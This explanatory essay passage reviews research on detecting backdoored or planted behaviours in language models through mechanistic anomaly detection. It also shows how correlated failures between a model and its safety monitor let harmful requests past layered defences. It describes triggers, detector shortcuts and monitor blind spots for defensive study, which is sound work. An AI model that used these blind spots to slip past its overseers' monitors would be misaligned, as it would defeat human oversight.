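Researchers have replaced full explanations with simpler measurements. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when the name came from another. Their main detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group. The detectors then had to flag when a model was following the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

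On arithmetic tasks, the best detectors separated the two modes almost perfectly. On other tasks, the results depended on the model. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether a text was positive or negative, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, and the best detector reached 0.74. Llama had learned the faulty behaviour on this task, so there was something to detect. No detector worked for every task and model. EleutherAI called the results discouraging in *MAD research update 2* and gave the work lower priority.

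The detectors could also take shortcuts. In an earlier version of the test, each mode had only one name, and detection was easier on most tasks. The detectors were probably recognising the name instead of how the model reached its answer.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss on each input changes, treating the model's own answer as correct. Losses on inputs that depend on the same parts of the network should rise and fall together.

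As a simplified example, suppose a model's score for "aeroplane" is

w₁ × (wings) + w₂ × (patch),

where the patch is a pattern that researchers have trained the model to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Let both weights be 3. A trusted photograph with wings and no patch scores 3, and so does a photograph of a dog with the patch and no wings. Now add small, independent random amounts to the two weights, many times over. The first score moves only with w₁ and the second only with w₂, so their correlation is 0 and the dog is flagged. Another ordinary photograph of an aeroplane would have a correlation of 1 with the trusted one. A photograph with both wings and the patch would have a correlation of 0.71.

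Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must lie mostly in directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the model's outputs on trusted examples, since otherwise ordinary testing would expose it. This freedom to change the parameters is also what makes a problem underspecified. They confirmed the argument in a very small network and say that larger ones may differ.

On language models with planted behaviours, the method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. In one test, the planted behaviour appeared whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The method scored 0.98 on this test, while a detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55. The method did less well on ordinary unfamiliar images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and images of similar but new classes, the version that judges each image as it arrives had an AUROC of 0.865, slightly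 below the 0.880 achieved by using the classifier's plain confidence. The method also took 12 to 26 seconds per example on language models, so the researchers suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has flagged.

Planted behaviours suit this method because researchers create them by adding a second mechanism to a model that already has a normal one. Many natural failures involve only one mechanism, as when the CoinRun agents kept running to the right. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that both the mechanism and the output must be sound on the trusted examples. In an underspecified problem, developers don't know whether the mechanism is sound.

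### When a second layer helps

People often estimate the risk of a layered system by multiplying the layers' failure rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently. Christiano and colleagues study this default assumption and show how badly it can go wrong. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime, so multiplying gives odds of about one in 190 that two consecutive numbers are both prime. This never happens, because one of them is always even. With a model and its monitor, hidden connections between their failures usually make joint failures more common than the multiplied estimate.

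Take a million requests that the system should refuse. The model wrongly answers 1% of them, and the monitor misses 1%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

| Relation between the failures | Requests that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| Independent | 100 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 1,090 |
| Each layer fails on half of the same unusual 1% of requests | about 2,525 |
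| Both fail on exactly the same requests | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures 11 times as common. In the third case, neither layer affects the other. Each fails on half of the 10,000 unusual requests and about 0.5% of the rest, or 1% overall. Both fail on a quarter of the unusual requests, or 2,500, and on about 25 of the others. Testing without the unusual requests would give an estimate of about 25 joint failures in a million, a hundredth of the true number.

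Unusual requests can easily have this effect, because the model and the monitor often learn from similar text. The monitor may even be a fine-tuned copy of a related model, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Changing only the monitor's detection method may not prevent shared failures. When Johnston and colleagues compared detectors that analysed internal activity in different ways, their AUROCs had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they did well and badly on the same ones. The correlation with a detector that measured how much each part of the network affected the answer was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

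Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe with a separate classifier. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and classifier together blocked more than the two classifiers did. They chose the weights for combining the scores using the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well. All the test requests concerned the same few kinds of weapon, so the result doesn't show that the probe and classifier would still tend to make different errors on a kind of request missing from the training data of both.

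When monitors are layered, the second layer can correct only the cases that the first sends to it. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that sent its uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. If the first layer had been the averaging probe, it would have confidently classified long harmful inputs as harmless, and most would never have reached Flash, which could have recognised them. Sending Flash a small random sample of the inputs that the probe had classified as harmless would reveal these errors, if the sample contained enough harmful inputs.

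Developers can measure how often both layers fail together by running them on the same inputs, for instance when they replay past conversations before a release. Again, this count is a poor guide to failures on requests unlike those in the replayed conversations. For such requests, it helps if the second layer relies on different information. A monitor that reads answers may catch a failure caused by a strange request if the harmful answer is of a familiar kind. Simple checks can help for the same reason, as did the wheel check that finally stopped Cruise's taxi.
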